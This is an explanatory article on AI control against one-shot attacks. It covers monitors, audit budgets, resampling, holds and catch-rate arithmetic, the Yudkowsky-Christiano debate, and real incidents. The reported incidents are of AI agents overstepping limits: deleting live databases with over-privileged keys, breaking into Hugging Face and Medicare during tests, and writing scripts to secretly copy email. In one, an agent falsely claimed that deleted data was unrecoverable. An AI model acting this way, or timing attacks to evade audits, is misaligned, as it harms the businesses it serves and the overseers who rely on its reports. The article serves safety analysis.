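# AI control against one-shot attacks: monitoring, auditing, resampling and blocking

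## What is a one-shot attack, and what is meant to stop it?

AI control is the part of AI safety that deals with AI systems their operators cannot fully trust. Alignment research tries to give a system the right aims, while control research develops checks to keep the system from causing damage in case alignment has failed without anyone noticing. These checks matter most for AI agents, which can run commands, edit files, send messages and move money, sometimes for hours with nobody watching.

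A one-shot attack is a single harmful action, or a short run of them, that does its damage before anyone can respond. Suppose an agent that looks after a company's servers issues 100,000 commands in a year, and one of them deletes the customer records and their backups. The company loses those records even though 99.999% of the agent's commands were fine. An untrusted model is a capable AI system that might do such a thing on purpose. Its operators may think this unlikely, but they can't rule it out.

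### Low stakes and high stakes

People can learn from most bad behaviour in software after it happens. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines this kind of case in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters. "Long" means much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. For example, if a customer-service model turns rude when a new group of customers arrives, the operators notice, train it on the new conversations, and the rudeness fades. The episode does little harm overall because each rude answer does little harm.

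Formally, suppose the system makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the expected value of the future, assuming the system behaves well at every later step. Let k be the number of decisions that pass before retraining can take account of what has just happened. The goal is to come within roughly ρk√T of what an aligned system would have achieved. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the loss per decision approaches zero as T grows. The proof of such a bound works only for convex losses, which excludes neural networks, and it needs an objective that scores every decision correctly. Christiano gives heuristic reasons to expect something similar for neural networks.

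Some invented numbers show where the bound stops being useful. With a million decisions and the fastest possible retraining (k = 1), if no decision can cost more than $10, the bound on total loss is on the order of $10,000, or about a cent per decision. If a single decision can destroy a firm worth $50 million, the same formula gives a bound on the order of $50 billion, which is useless because it is a thousand times what the firm is worth. Faster retraining can't help, because k is already at its minimum of one decision, and the attack needs only one. The only quantity left to reduce is ρ, the damage a single decision can do.

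The total loss is the sum, over all decisions, of the gap between what an aligned system would have achieved and what the actual system achieved. In the customer-service case, many decisions each add a small loss, and retraining reduces these losses. In a one-shot attack, nearly every decision adds no loss and one adds an enormous loss, which an average over the earlier decisions would not reveal.

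Besides a big loss, Christiano's definition rules out quick damage to the training process itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retells an accident that shows why this matters in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when, in November 1982, engineers sent it a software update to help its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive an update to fix the mistake, and NASA never regained contact. Nobody attacked Viking 1, but its loss resembles a one-shot attack, and the action that caused it looked like routine maintenance.

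An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects with reasonable effort and expense. This depends as much on the environment as on the command. Deleting a file, for example, is irreversible only if there is no good backup. The share of an agent's actions that are irreversible has to be measured.

Low-stakes settings can still be dangerous. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days, and he thinks AI could still do huge harm there if people could not understand the pieces. He splits the alignment problem roughly into low stakes and "handling catastrophes", and one-shot attacks fall under the second part. He chose to begin with low stakes partly because he didn't quite know how to formulate the problem of catastrophes.

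### The path of one action

Suppose the server agent proposes a command that deletes a directory of old backups. The command is only text until it runs. Before then, a monitor scores it, an audit may examine it, the agent may have to produce the step again, and a hold may delay it. Each check does a different job, and a real deployment might use only some of them or put them in another order.

The trusted monitor is a model that scores how suspicious each proposed action is. Operators judge it safe, usually because it is weaker than the untrusted model. People can't read 100,000 commands carefully, but the monitor is cheap enough to run on all of them. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the safeguards stop before they take effect, so flagging a harmful action doesn't count unless the action is then stopped.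 Flagging at lower levels of suspicion generally raises both rates. A model weak enough to seem safe may also be too weak to detect what is wrong with a clever command.

An audit is a close examination of a particular action, by a person or by some slower and more expensive process. Audits are needed to find out what a command would really do, because a suspicion score is only a guess. The audit budget is the number of actions that can be audited in a given period, and it is always small compared with the total number of actions. For example, 100 audits chosen at random from 100,000 commands would have a one in a thousand chance of including the fatal one. Auditing an action after it has run can inform retraining, which is valuable in a low-stakes setting, but it can't restore deleted backups.

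Resampling means having the model produce its next step again from the same situation, so that operators can compare the proposals. If an agent proposes deleting a directory once, then proposes compressing the files on nine further attempts, the deletion stands out when it might not have on its own. The operators can then examine the deletion more closely or run one of the other proposals instead. Resampling doesn't require anyone to know in advance what an attack looks like, but it does require the harmful step to be unusual for that model in that situation.

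A hold is a delay between when an action is proposed and when it is executed, during which someone can refuse it. It gives the other checks time that a one-shot attack would otherwise not leave them. Holding every command would make the agent useless, so irreversible commands are the natural ones to hold. In Christiano's terms, a hold acts on ρ. If every irreversible action had to wait for a check that worked, any single decision could do less damage, and the situation would be much closer to the low-stakes case. That condition is hard to meet, because someone has to recognise which actions are irreversible and the check has to be good.

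Parts of this arrangement are now close to official advice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene while an agent is running among its research priorities. Auditability, interruptibility and human oversight are among the ten principles for managing agents in its companion report. The same document acknowledges that the evidence behind such principles varies considerably in maturity.

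### Two kinds of adversary

How useful any of these safeguards is depends on what produces the harmful action. A choosing attacker is a system that waits for the moment it judges best to attack, and behaves well until then so that it can reach that moment. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars, which does not reveal whether they can be trusted with a billion, because they can think about whether now is a good time to steal. A clean record therefore does not distinguish an honest person from a patient thief.

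A random lapse is harmful conduct that appears unpredictably, without the model choosing the moment. One possible cause is a rare shift of persona, in which a model that normally plays a helpful assistant slips into a hostile character for a few steps. Its actions during the lapse can be as deliberate and destructive as in an attack whose timing it chose. But a lapse is as likely to happen in a test environment with nothing to break as when the agent has access to the backups.

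If a model lapses at random, its past behaviour is a good guide to its future behaviour, as long as the model and its work stay much the same. A thousand days without a lapse are evidence that lapses are rare, and a lapse seen in testing is an example of what operators fear. Those thousand days are much weaker evidence if the model chooses when to attack, because it would behave well on purpose while it waited. Real systems might fall somewhere in between. For example, a model might have a weak preference for attacking at good moments and poor judgement about which moments those are.

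### The argument that there is no second try

The most pessimistic account of an attacker that chooses when to act comes from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they divide AI development into two periods: Before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and After, when it could succeed if it tried. All testing that people can survive happens Before, but the resulting methods have to work After, under conditions that nobody has been able to test.

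Their example is a co-worker called Bob, whom someone is considering making dictator of a country. The cautious step would be to make him mock dictator of a town first. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still beat him up and deny him the job. He also couldn't order the army to intimidate parliament, so his behavior in the town would be little evidence of what he'd do once he had that option.

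An obvious safeguard is to make a weaker AI believe it could seize power, see what it does, and train it not to try. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI that falls for fake options is a different AI from one that sees real ones. Applying the results to the stronger AI requires a theory of how such minds change as they become more capable, and that theory would get its first real test in the After period.

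Their case concerns human extinction, and it is weaker when the stakes are lower. A company that loses its records to an agent may get no second try, but every other company can read about what happened. Yudkowsky draws this distinction when he discusses the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA lost three days before it was due to enter orbit. A manager who had staked a career on the mission had only one shot, but humanity survived and could build other probes. Whether there is a second try therefore always depends on whose is meant, and most of the one-shot attacks that today's agents could carry out would deny one to a particular organisation rather than to humanity.

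The main reply is that developers will get practice before the decisive case. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an alignment researcher argues that because capabilities have so far grown continuously, there will be many generations of Bob, each with somewhat more real responsibility than the last. For the catastrophe to come as a surprise, every generation would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still being imperfect at its other tasks. The researcher finds that very unlikely, and expects visible failures of growing size well before any final one. People might explain those failures away, but then they would have had many shots and missed them all. Joe Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) adds that developers might catch AIs attempting to take over and learn from that, and that humans landed on the moon at the first attempt after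 practising in similar enough settings with lower stakes.

Yudkowsky accepts that earlier failures teach something. He writes that the Mars Observer would have failed sooner without the probes that came before it, but that what NASA had learned from them still wasn't enough. The disagreement is therefore about how much earlier failures help. Sam Marks, commenting under Yudkowsky's post, accepts that each level of AI capability carries some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe. He thinks preparation with weaker systems can reduce that chance substantially, depending on how much time there is, how well people use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. He also complains, fairly, that the post does little to settle how large the effect is. Historical analogies can show that lessons sometimes fail to transfer, but not how often lessons from weaker AI systems will fail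 to.

A commenter under the non-review supposes that AIs above some level of skill can reliably lie in wait undetected, and that a takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the schemers that were bad at hiding, which may differ in important ways from the ones that matter. The reviewer answers that a tendency to act covertly would itself change gradually from one generation to the next, so researchers would notice it. Another commenter suggests that some AIs might strike early, despite poor odds, because they expect stronger rivals later. Either the gradual change or an early strike would give a warning, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it would be a clear one. In *Will there be warning shots?* they predict that slightly more competent escape attempts will each seem like old news.

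The reply seems strong for attackers with poor judgement and for random lapses, which should happen early and often enough to study if they happen at all. It is weaker for a patient attacker with good judgement, and nobody has shown how common such attackers would be. Safeguards that act on the single command avoid some of this dispute, because they can stop an attack even if nobody knew the system's intentions beforehand. But a commenter in the same discussion points out that even monitoring improved after every attempt it caught gets its final test only when an AI really can take over, and if it fails then, nobody can improve it and run the test again.

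## Can one action or one session of an AI agent do lasting damage?

A single command from an AI agent can destroy a company's data in seconds, and this has happened to several companies since 2025. Whether the loss is permanent usually depends on whether someone kept a backup that the command didn't reach. Knowing how often agents take irreversible actions makes these accidents easier to judge.

### How many actions are irreversible?

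Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often AI agents take irreversible actions in real use. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from the interface through which other businesses build its Claude models into their own software. A tool call is one request by the model to do something outside the conversation, such as running code or sending a message. Claude classified the calls. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

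If 0.8% of the server agent's 100,000 commands a year were irreversible, that would be 800 commands, or about two a day. One person could carefully check that many before they run. Most of the 800 would be harmless. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which can't be undone but rarely matters much. Deleting a database, however, counts as reversible if there is a good backup, even if restoring it takes three days and the company loses some customers.

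The figure is so small that modest classification errors could change it a lot. If Claude was right about every call it labelled irreversible, but 1 in 100 of the calls it labelled reversible were really irreversible, the true share would be about 1.8%, more than double the estimate. If Claude instead wrongly labelled 0.8% of reversible calls as irreversible, those errors alone could account for the whole figure. Anthropic validated the classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy constraints kept its researchers from inspecting the underlying calls by hand.

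The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes reported a human who wasn't there. When Anthropic's researchers checked a set of classifications manually, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved. Involvement also fell as the work got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. These averages don't show how often someone was involved in the irreversible actions specifically. If involvement didn't depend on whether an action was irreversible, at least 27% of the irreversible calls would have had nobody involved, which for the server agent comes to about 216 commands a year. It probably does depend on that, but it's hard to know whether the real share is higher or lower. Operators may watch dangerous work more closely, or dangerous actions may be concentrated in the long, complex tasks that people watch least.

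The numbers are rough for other reasons too. They cover one provider's models between late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and it believes many of the most alarming calls were security tests. It also couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed an action later. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where programmers routinely keep every earlier version of their work, so changes are unusually easy to undo. The irreversible share could well be higher in finance or medicine, where Anthropic expects agents to spread.

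### Reversible steps with an irreversible result

For one-shot attacks, the study's most serious limit is that Anthropic had to look at each call in isolation because it could not reliably link the calls in its sample into sessions. Whether an action can be undone often depends on what came before it.

Suppose a company keeps its customer records in two places, A and B. Deleting either copy is reversible as long as the other exists, because the company can copy the records back. An agent that deletes both destroys the records. The second deletion is irreversible, but nobody could tell this from the command alone. A classifier given only the command "delete B" and the fact that the company normally keeps two copies would label the deletion reversible even if A were already gone.

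Damage that is reversible at first can also become permanent as time passes. If a storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days, an agent might shorten that period to one day and then delete some files. An administrator could restore the setting and recover the files that afternoon, but after a day the service would erase them permanently without the agent doing anything more.

Small changes can also add up to lasting damage. If an agent alters 10,000 customer records and each takes a minute to correct, the repair takes 167 hours, or about four working weeks, assuming someone can tell the altered records from the correct ones. Each edit would look reversible on its own, but undoing all of them may take more time than anyone can reasonably spend.

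Leaks of information are even harder to undo. If an agent makes a private folder public and makes it private again ten minutes later, the settings are back to what they were, but anyone who copied the contents in between still has them.

So a count of irreversible actions understates how much irreversible damage an agent could do. To catch these combinations, a check has to consider the command along with how many copies are left, how long deleted files remain recoverable, and what the agent has already changed.

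Longer sessions leave more room for such combinations. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasts about 45 seconds. But stretches at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling slightly. New users let the agent run without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are still watching. That may be right, but an interruption can only prevent damage if it comes before the harmful action.

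### Accidents with a single command

*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports an account by Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Crane says that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of a system that developers use for testing. It ran into a problem with its login details and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found a key in an unrelated file, with far wider powers than the job needed, and used it to send the command. The volume had the same name in the test system and the live one. The command deleted the company's live database and its backup.

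Crane says that the incident took nine seconds and that he was watching. He had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration. His customers lost their reservation records and new sign-ups, and the storage provider, Railway, at first indicated that it couldn't recover anything. Three days later, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete, and that Railway then extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours.

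So the deletion was reversible, though neither Crane nor Railway knew this at the time. There was the same uncertainty in an earlier case at Replit, a company whose agent writes and runs software for people who may not be programmers. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was trying out the agent when it deleted his live database. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and the deletion happened during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the live system. The freeze was an instruction to the agent, and it didn't prevent the deletion.

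The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. In posts from that day, reproduced by LatestLY (2025), Lemkin first repeated this claim and then found that the restore function worked. Replit attributed the false claim to hallucination, according to SFist (2025), and began automatically separating its customers' test databases from their live ones. An agent's own statement about whether something can be undone is therefore poor evidence. The same doubt applies to some extent to Anthropic's 0.8%, which also relies on a model's judgement, although Anthropic's classifier was a different model and had no mistake of its own to explain.

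The third case is disputed. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, suffered an interruption to a tool that customers use to track their spending. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Reuters, the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon blames user error, not AI. It says the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Even so, Amazon now requires a second person to review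 access to live systems.

The two accounts disagree mainly about who was to blame, and both could be largely true. An agent can choose a drastic fix because a person gave it permissions it should never have had. Neither account describes lasting damage, since AWS got the service running again.

A less prominent case may have ended worse. The Japanese technology site @IT describes a December 2025 report in which a user asked Claude Code to tidy up the packages in an old project. The agent ran a command to delete the user's whole home directory, including stored passwords, and the data was reportedly unrecoverable. The user was an individual who presumably had no cloud provider with hidden copies.

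Cases like these are a fairly large part of the public record. The security company Cyera reviewed 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 344 that concerned companies, according to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report on the count. Cyera found real damage in 137 of the 344, and deleted data caused the damage in 65 of those. Cyera sells data protection, and companies probably keep many accidents quiet, so the count is a poor measure of how often agents delete things, but it is some evidence that deletion is one of the main ways agents do damage.

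None of these agents seems to have wanted to cause harm. They were trying to finish a task and chose a destructive way to do it. An agent that did want to cause harm could have sent the same commands with the same permissions in the same nine seconds, and it would also have had a reason to look for the other copies first.

### How long did intrusions go unnoticed?

In 2026, agents from two leading AI developers broke into other organisations' systems during testing and research. The dates are the most useful facts about these intrusions for understanding one-shot attacks.

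The best-known victim is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, Reuters) dates the intrusion to 11 to 13 July, citing a Hugging Face co-founder. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and described it publicly on 16 July. People familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI realised its own agent was responsible only after that announcement. Its staff found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and the two companies first spoke about the intrusion on or around 20 July. OpenAI said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't specify them.

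The gap was much longer at Medicare, Australia's health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents that a minister tabled in parliament in November 2026. An OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into a statistics portal early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, using an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. The news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email.

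Anthropic's incidents happened during tests of hacking skill that were supposed to run without an internet connection but had one. The earliest was in April, according to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*. Anthropic halted the tests on 23 July, found the incidents the next day, told the affected organisations on 27 July and made the incidents public on 30 July.

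| Intrusion | When it happened | When the developer noticed | Gap | When the victim heard from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11–13 July | 18–20 July | 7 to 9 days from the start | About 20 July |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI's agent) | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | Up to 54 days | 10 September; staff saw the email on 11 September |
| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | From April | 24 July | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 27 July |

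The developer did not stop the intrusion while it was happening in any of these cases. Each discovery seems to have followed from an earlier one. OpenAI realised what had happened after Hugging Face's public post, and found the Medicare case in a retrospective review that it began after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic started its own review because of OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, and had its answer within three days. That speed suggests that the records already existed and nobody had looked at them in the right way. A plausible reason, reported by Satter and colleagues, is that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, which produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

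The harmful runs were also rare. Kumari reports in *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents in six of them, about one run in 23,500. A company that read a few hundred transcripts at random would almost certainly have missed all six.

In the Hugging Face break-in, the k in Christiano's bound (the delay before retraining can respond) was very large. Shivam, in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, cites Hugging Face's finding that the intruder carried out about 17,600 actions, or roughly five a minute over two and a half days. The intruder had finished all of them before OpenAI knew there was anything to correct.

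Outsiders did better in some cases. Hugging Face contained its intrusion within days. When Anthropic's Mythos 5 model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, the library's automated security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded it. A response within an hour is much faster than one that takes three months, but it is still far too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

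### Costly and catastrophic harm

Harm is costly if the wider world can absorb it, even when the victim can't, as when a firm loses its records and goes bankrupt. Harm is catastrophic if it is too large for the wider world to absorb. Examples are mass deaths, the long-term failure of services that millions of people depend on, and an AI system that nobody can shut down.

The cases described so far did limited damage at worst, and some did almost none. According to Shivam, the only customer content the agents accessed at Hugging Face was a set of answers to the test they were taking. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had reached patient records. In the most serious of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude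 Opus 4.7 got into a live database with several hundred rows of data. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* adds that the model downloaded user data and deleted records.

The total number of incidents is far larger than these cases suggest. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites a report by the news site Axios that the developers had counted tens of thousands of incidents, most not known to have caused real-world harm. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, its highest rate so far. These are counts of misbehaviour, so a rise doesn't mean the worst case is getting worse. It could be partly because more agents are in use and more people are looking for incidents.

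In a later disclosure, on 18 November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient after its context (the text it was working from) was reset. The agent never ran the scripts, but if it had, nobody could have recalled the emails. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. If so, this was closer to a random lapse than to an attack the model had timed.

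### Could a catastrophe fit into one session?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the step from damaging incidents to much larger ones may be short. At a conference in November 2026, he said that OpenAI had lost control of a big part of its own computing infrastructure to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. He said that losses of control had so far happened in cyberspace but "could easily occur in financial markets". Markets are a worrying example because one trader's losses can force others to sell within minutes. Several US banks are reportedly restricting what their own agents can access, which suggests that they take the possibility seriously.

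One session may be enough for a catastrophe because an agent with the right permissions can do damage in seconds, while developers have taken between a week and several months to notice intrusions. A session can also be long. If agents can carry out 17,600 actions over a few days without their developer noticing, they have time for elaborate plans within one session.

The harm from one session may take weeks to unfold, as long as the agent takes the step that makes it unstoppable during the session. After Mythos 5 uploaded its package, the package spread to other machines without further action from the model, because other people's systems downloaded it. It is easier to imagine an agent starting a catastrophe in one session than completing one in that time.

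However, nothing close to this has happened, despite tens of thousands of incidents. Large systems consist of parts that fail separately. The AWS interruption, for instance, took down one service in one region because the permissions extended no further. No agent today is known to have credentials for every system, and most ways of killing large numbers of people require materials, equipment and human help. These take time to arrange, and each gives someone a chance to notice the plan.

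A long plan also has many places to fail. If an attack needs 50 steps and each works 95% of the time, all 50 succeed in only about 8% of attempts. This is a decent reason to doubt that mediocre agents would succeed at careful schemes, but it assumes that a failed step ends the attempt. The agents at Hugging Face tried another route when one failed. Retries raise the odds of success, but they also create more activity to detect. Hugging Face detected the activity within days. Whether that would be soon enough depends on how early in the attack the irreversible step comes.

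A catastrophe completed within a single session looks unlikely with the access that agents are known to have now. This conclusion depends much more on the access than on the agents. Operators can also check permissions directly, by working out the worst command that each key an agent holds, or could find, would allow. Nobody had done this at PocketOS, where the check would have shown that one command could destroy all of the business's data. For an agent that runs a payment network or a power grid, the worst command might be catastrophic, however well the agent had behaved so far.

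The record of small harms is less reassuring than it looks, because almost all of it comes from systems that weren't trying to do damage. Anthropic found no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own", and according to OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face was a by-product of trying to pass a test. How much damage agents like these do depends on where the task happens to lead them. An agent that was trying to do damage would probably do more with the same access, and if it could choose when to act, it might leave no record of small harms beforehand.

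## How likely is a limited number of checks to find one bad action?

If an agent's record gives no warning of an attack, operators have to find the harmful command itself, and they can examine only a few commands closely. Their chance of finding it depends heavily on how they choose which commands to check. In the example that follows, that chance ranges from 0.1% to about 80% for the same number of checks.

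Suppose the server agent now issues 100,000 actions a day, and on one day exactly one of them is harmful and irreversible. The operators can audit 100 actions a day. Assume that an audit always recognises a harmful action and always finishes before the action runs. Both assumptions are optimistic, but they simplify the arithmetic, because the chance of catching the harmful action is then the chance that the auditors pick it.

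### Random audits

The simplest plan is to audit m of the n actions, chosen at random. The first audit misses the harmful action with probability (n − 1)/n. If it misses, n − 1 actions remain, so the second audit misses with probability (n − 2)/(n − 1), and so on until the last audit, which misses with probability (n − m)/(n − m + 1). Multiplying these fractions gives (n − m)/n as the chance that every audit misses, so the chance of catching the harmful action is m/n.

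With 100 random audits among 100,000 daily actions, the chance of catching the one bad action is 0.1%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 95,000 audits a day. An opinion poll of 1,000 people works about as well in a large country as in a small one because it estimates an average. Looking for one bad action is more like trying to find one particular person through random interviews, which would mean questioning nearly everyone in the country.

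Nuclear inspectors face the same problem, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't measure every container of uranium in a plant and has to measure a random sample. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger et al., 2021) splits the chance of detection into two parts: the chance that inspectors select a container with missing material, and the chance that their measurement then reveals the loss. In one of its examples, inspectors measure 44 of 500 cylinders of enriched uranium. If somebody has emptied one cylinder almost completely, any measurement of it will reveal the loss, so the chance of detection is 44/500, or 8.8%. For the server agent, the second part is the chance that auditors recognise a harmful action when they check it. If they recognised only 70% of the harmful actions they checked, every catch rate in the server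 agent example would fall by 30%.

The IAEA also sorts containers into groups of similar items and makes a separate sampling plan for each group. The operators can do something similar by auditing only irreversible actions. Anthropic measured that 0.8% of actions were irreversible. At that rate, 800 of the day's 100,000 actions are irreversible, and 100 random audits among those 800 have a 12.5% chance of catching the harmful one. This is 125 times the chance from the same number of audits spread across all 100,000 actions.

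### Scores, thresholds and the audit budget

In a random audit, the operators choose actions regardless of what they look like. They can instead audit only the actions that the trusted monitor scores above some suspicion threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate and the false alarm rate.

Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless actions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Its scores for harmful actions follow a second bell curve of the same width, centred two standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). This monitor is fairly good. It would give a random harmful action a higher score than a random harmless one about 92% of the time. A threshold halfway between the two centres would flag 84% of harmful actions and 16% of harmless ones.

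Unfortunately, 16% of 100,000 is 16,000 false alarms a day. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a similar hypothetical example, in which 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, take a lie detector test that is more accurate than the council believed real ones to be. With a sensitive threshold, 8 of the spies fail the test, but so do 1,598 loyal employees. With a threshold set to reduce false alarms, only 39 loyal employees fail, but only 2 of the spies do. The council called the choice between these outcomes unacceptable.

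Operators with a fixed audit budget have to set the threshold to fit it. If they can audit 100 actions out of 100,000, only about 0.1% of actions can exceed the threshold. On a bell curve, that point is 3.09 standard deviations above the centre. The harmful curve is centred at 2, so a harmful action has to score 1.09 standard deviations above the harmful average to be audited. About 14% of harmful actions score that high.

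If the operators consider only the 800 irreversible actions, they can audit 12.5% of them, and the threshold drops to 1.15 standard deviations. This is below the centre of the harmful curve, and about 80% of harmful actions exceed it. In general, the catch rate is 1 − Φ(z − d), where z is the threshold, d is the gap between the two centres, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

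The size of the gap matters a great deal:

| Gap between the curves (standard deviations) | 100 audits among all 100,000 actions | 100 audits among the 800 irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (scores are useless, same as random audits) | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 2% | 44% |
| 2 | 14% | 80% |
| 3 | 46% | 97% |

Extra audits raise the catch rate slowly. With a gap of two, doubling the budget to 200 audits increases it from 14% to 19% over all actions. Operators who don't know which actions are irreversible would need about 12,300 audits a day to reach 80%.

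### What could go wrong with the 80%

The 80% catch rate depends on the operators identifying irreversible actions correctly, especially the harmful one. Suppose they correctly label 800 actions as irreversible, but 1% of the actions they leave unlabelled are also irreversible, as might have happened with Anthropic's classifier. Then 1,792 actions are irreversible, and fewer than half of them are eligible for an audit. If the harmful action is equally likely to be any of the 1,792, the catch rate falls from 80% to about 36%. Labelling all 1,792 correctly would raise it to about 66% with the same 100 audits.

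An action outside the audited group has no chance of being caught, so it is worth keeping a few audits for the rest. Using 90 audits on the 800 irreversible actions and 10 on the most suspicious of the other 99,200 reduces the catch rate in the first group only from 80% to 78%. It raises the chance of catching a harmful action in the second group from zero to about 4%, which is still poor.

The calculation also uses the same gap of two standard deviations for both groups, which may be too optimistic. A harmful deletion looks suspicious partly because it is a deletion, and many of the 800 irreversible actions are probably deletions too. The monitor would have to tell a bad deletion from a routine one, which is harder than telling it from a command that lists files. If the gap within the 800 were only one standard deviation, the catch rate would be 44%.

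The bell curves are also a simplification, which matters most at the extremes. When operators audit only 0.1% of actions, the catch rate depends heavily on the few harmless actions with the highest scores. Real work includes some very strange but legitimate commands, such as wiping an old server or running a security test. If 50 of these scored above almost everything else each day, they would take up half the audits, and the catch rate over all actions would fall from 14% to about 10%.

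Most commands have to run before the day ends, so the operators can't wait until midnight to pick the 100 highest-scoring actions to audit. They have to set the threshold in advance, using scores from earlier days. The number of flags will then vary, mostly between about 80 and 120 a day if flags arrive independently, and by more if the agent's work changes. If the operators have only enough budget for 100 audits a day, some flagged actions will go unaudited on busy days.

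Finally, the model treats the harmful action's score as a random draw from the harmful curve. This is reasonable for a random lapse, but much less so for an attacker who chooses when to act.

### Why repeated attempts are easier to catch

A 14% chance of detecting each attempt is low against an attacker who needs only one attempt, but quite good against one who has to keep trying. If detections are independent, the chance that twenty attempts all go undetected is 0.86^20, or about 5%, so the operators would detect at least one about 95% of the time.

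Weak checks are often good enough in low-stakes cases such as shoplifting or expense fraud, because people who keep trying are eventually caught. If each attempt has a 14% chance of being caught, the first detection comes on the seventh attempt on average, after about six successes. If each success costs the company $100, it has lost about $600 by the time it discovers the problem. But if a single success destroys the customer database and its backups, catching the other attempts doesn't undo the damage.

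The 95% figure also holds only if the twenty attempts are independent. An agent that sends the same command in the same situation twenty times will probably get nearly the same score each time. If the monitor doesn't understand that kind of command, it could easily miss all twenty. The 95% is more like an upper limit on the chance of catching an attacker who keeps repeating one trick.

Security researchers have looked for ways to use repeated alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies how companies should respond to alarms about possible hackers, given that acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond. Waiting can make sense when a hacker is likely to set off further alarms, but it can't help if the first alarm concerns a command that will do all the damage within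 seconds.

### Why nearly all flags are false

Even when a flag does appear, it is probably a false alarm. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged action is really harmful:

P(harmful | flagged) = P(harmful) × P(flagged | harmful) ÷ P(flagged)

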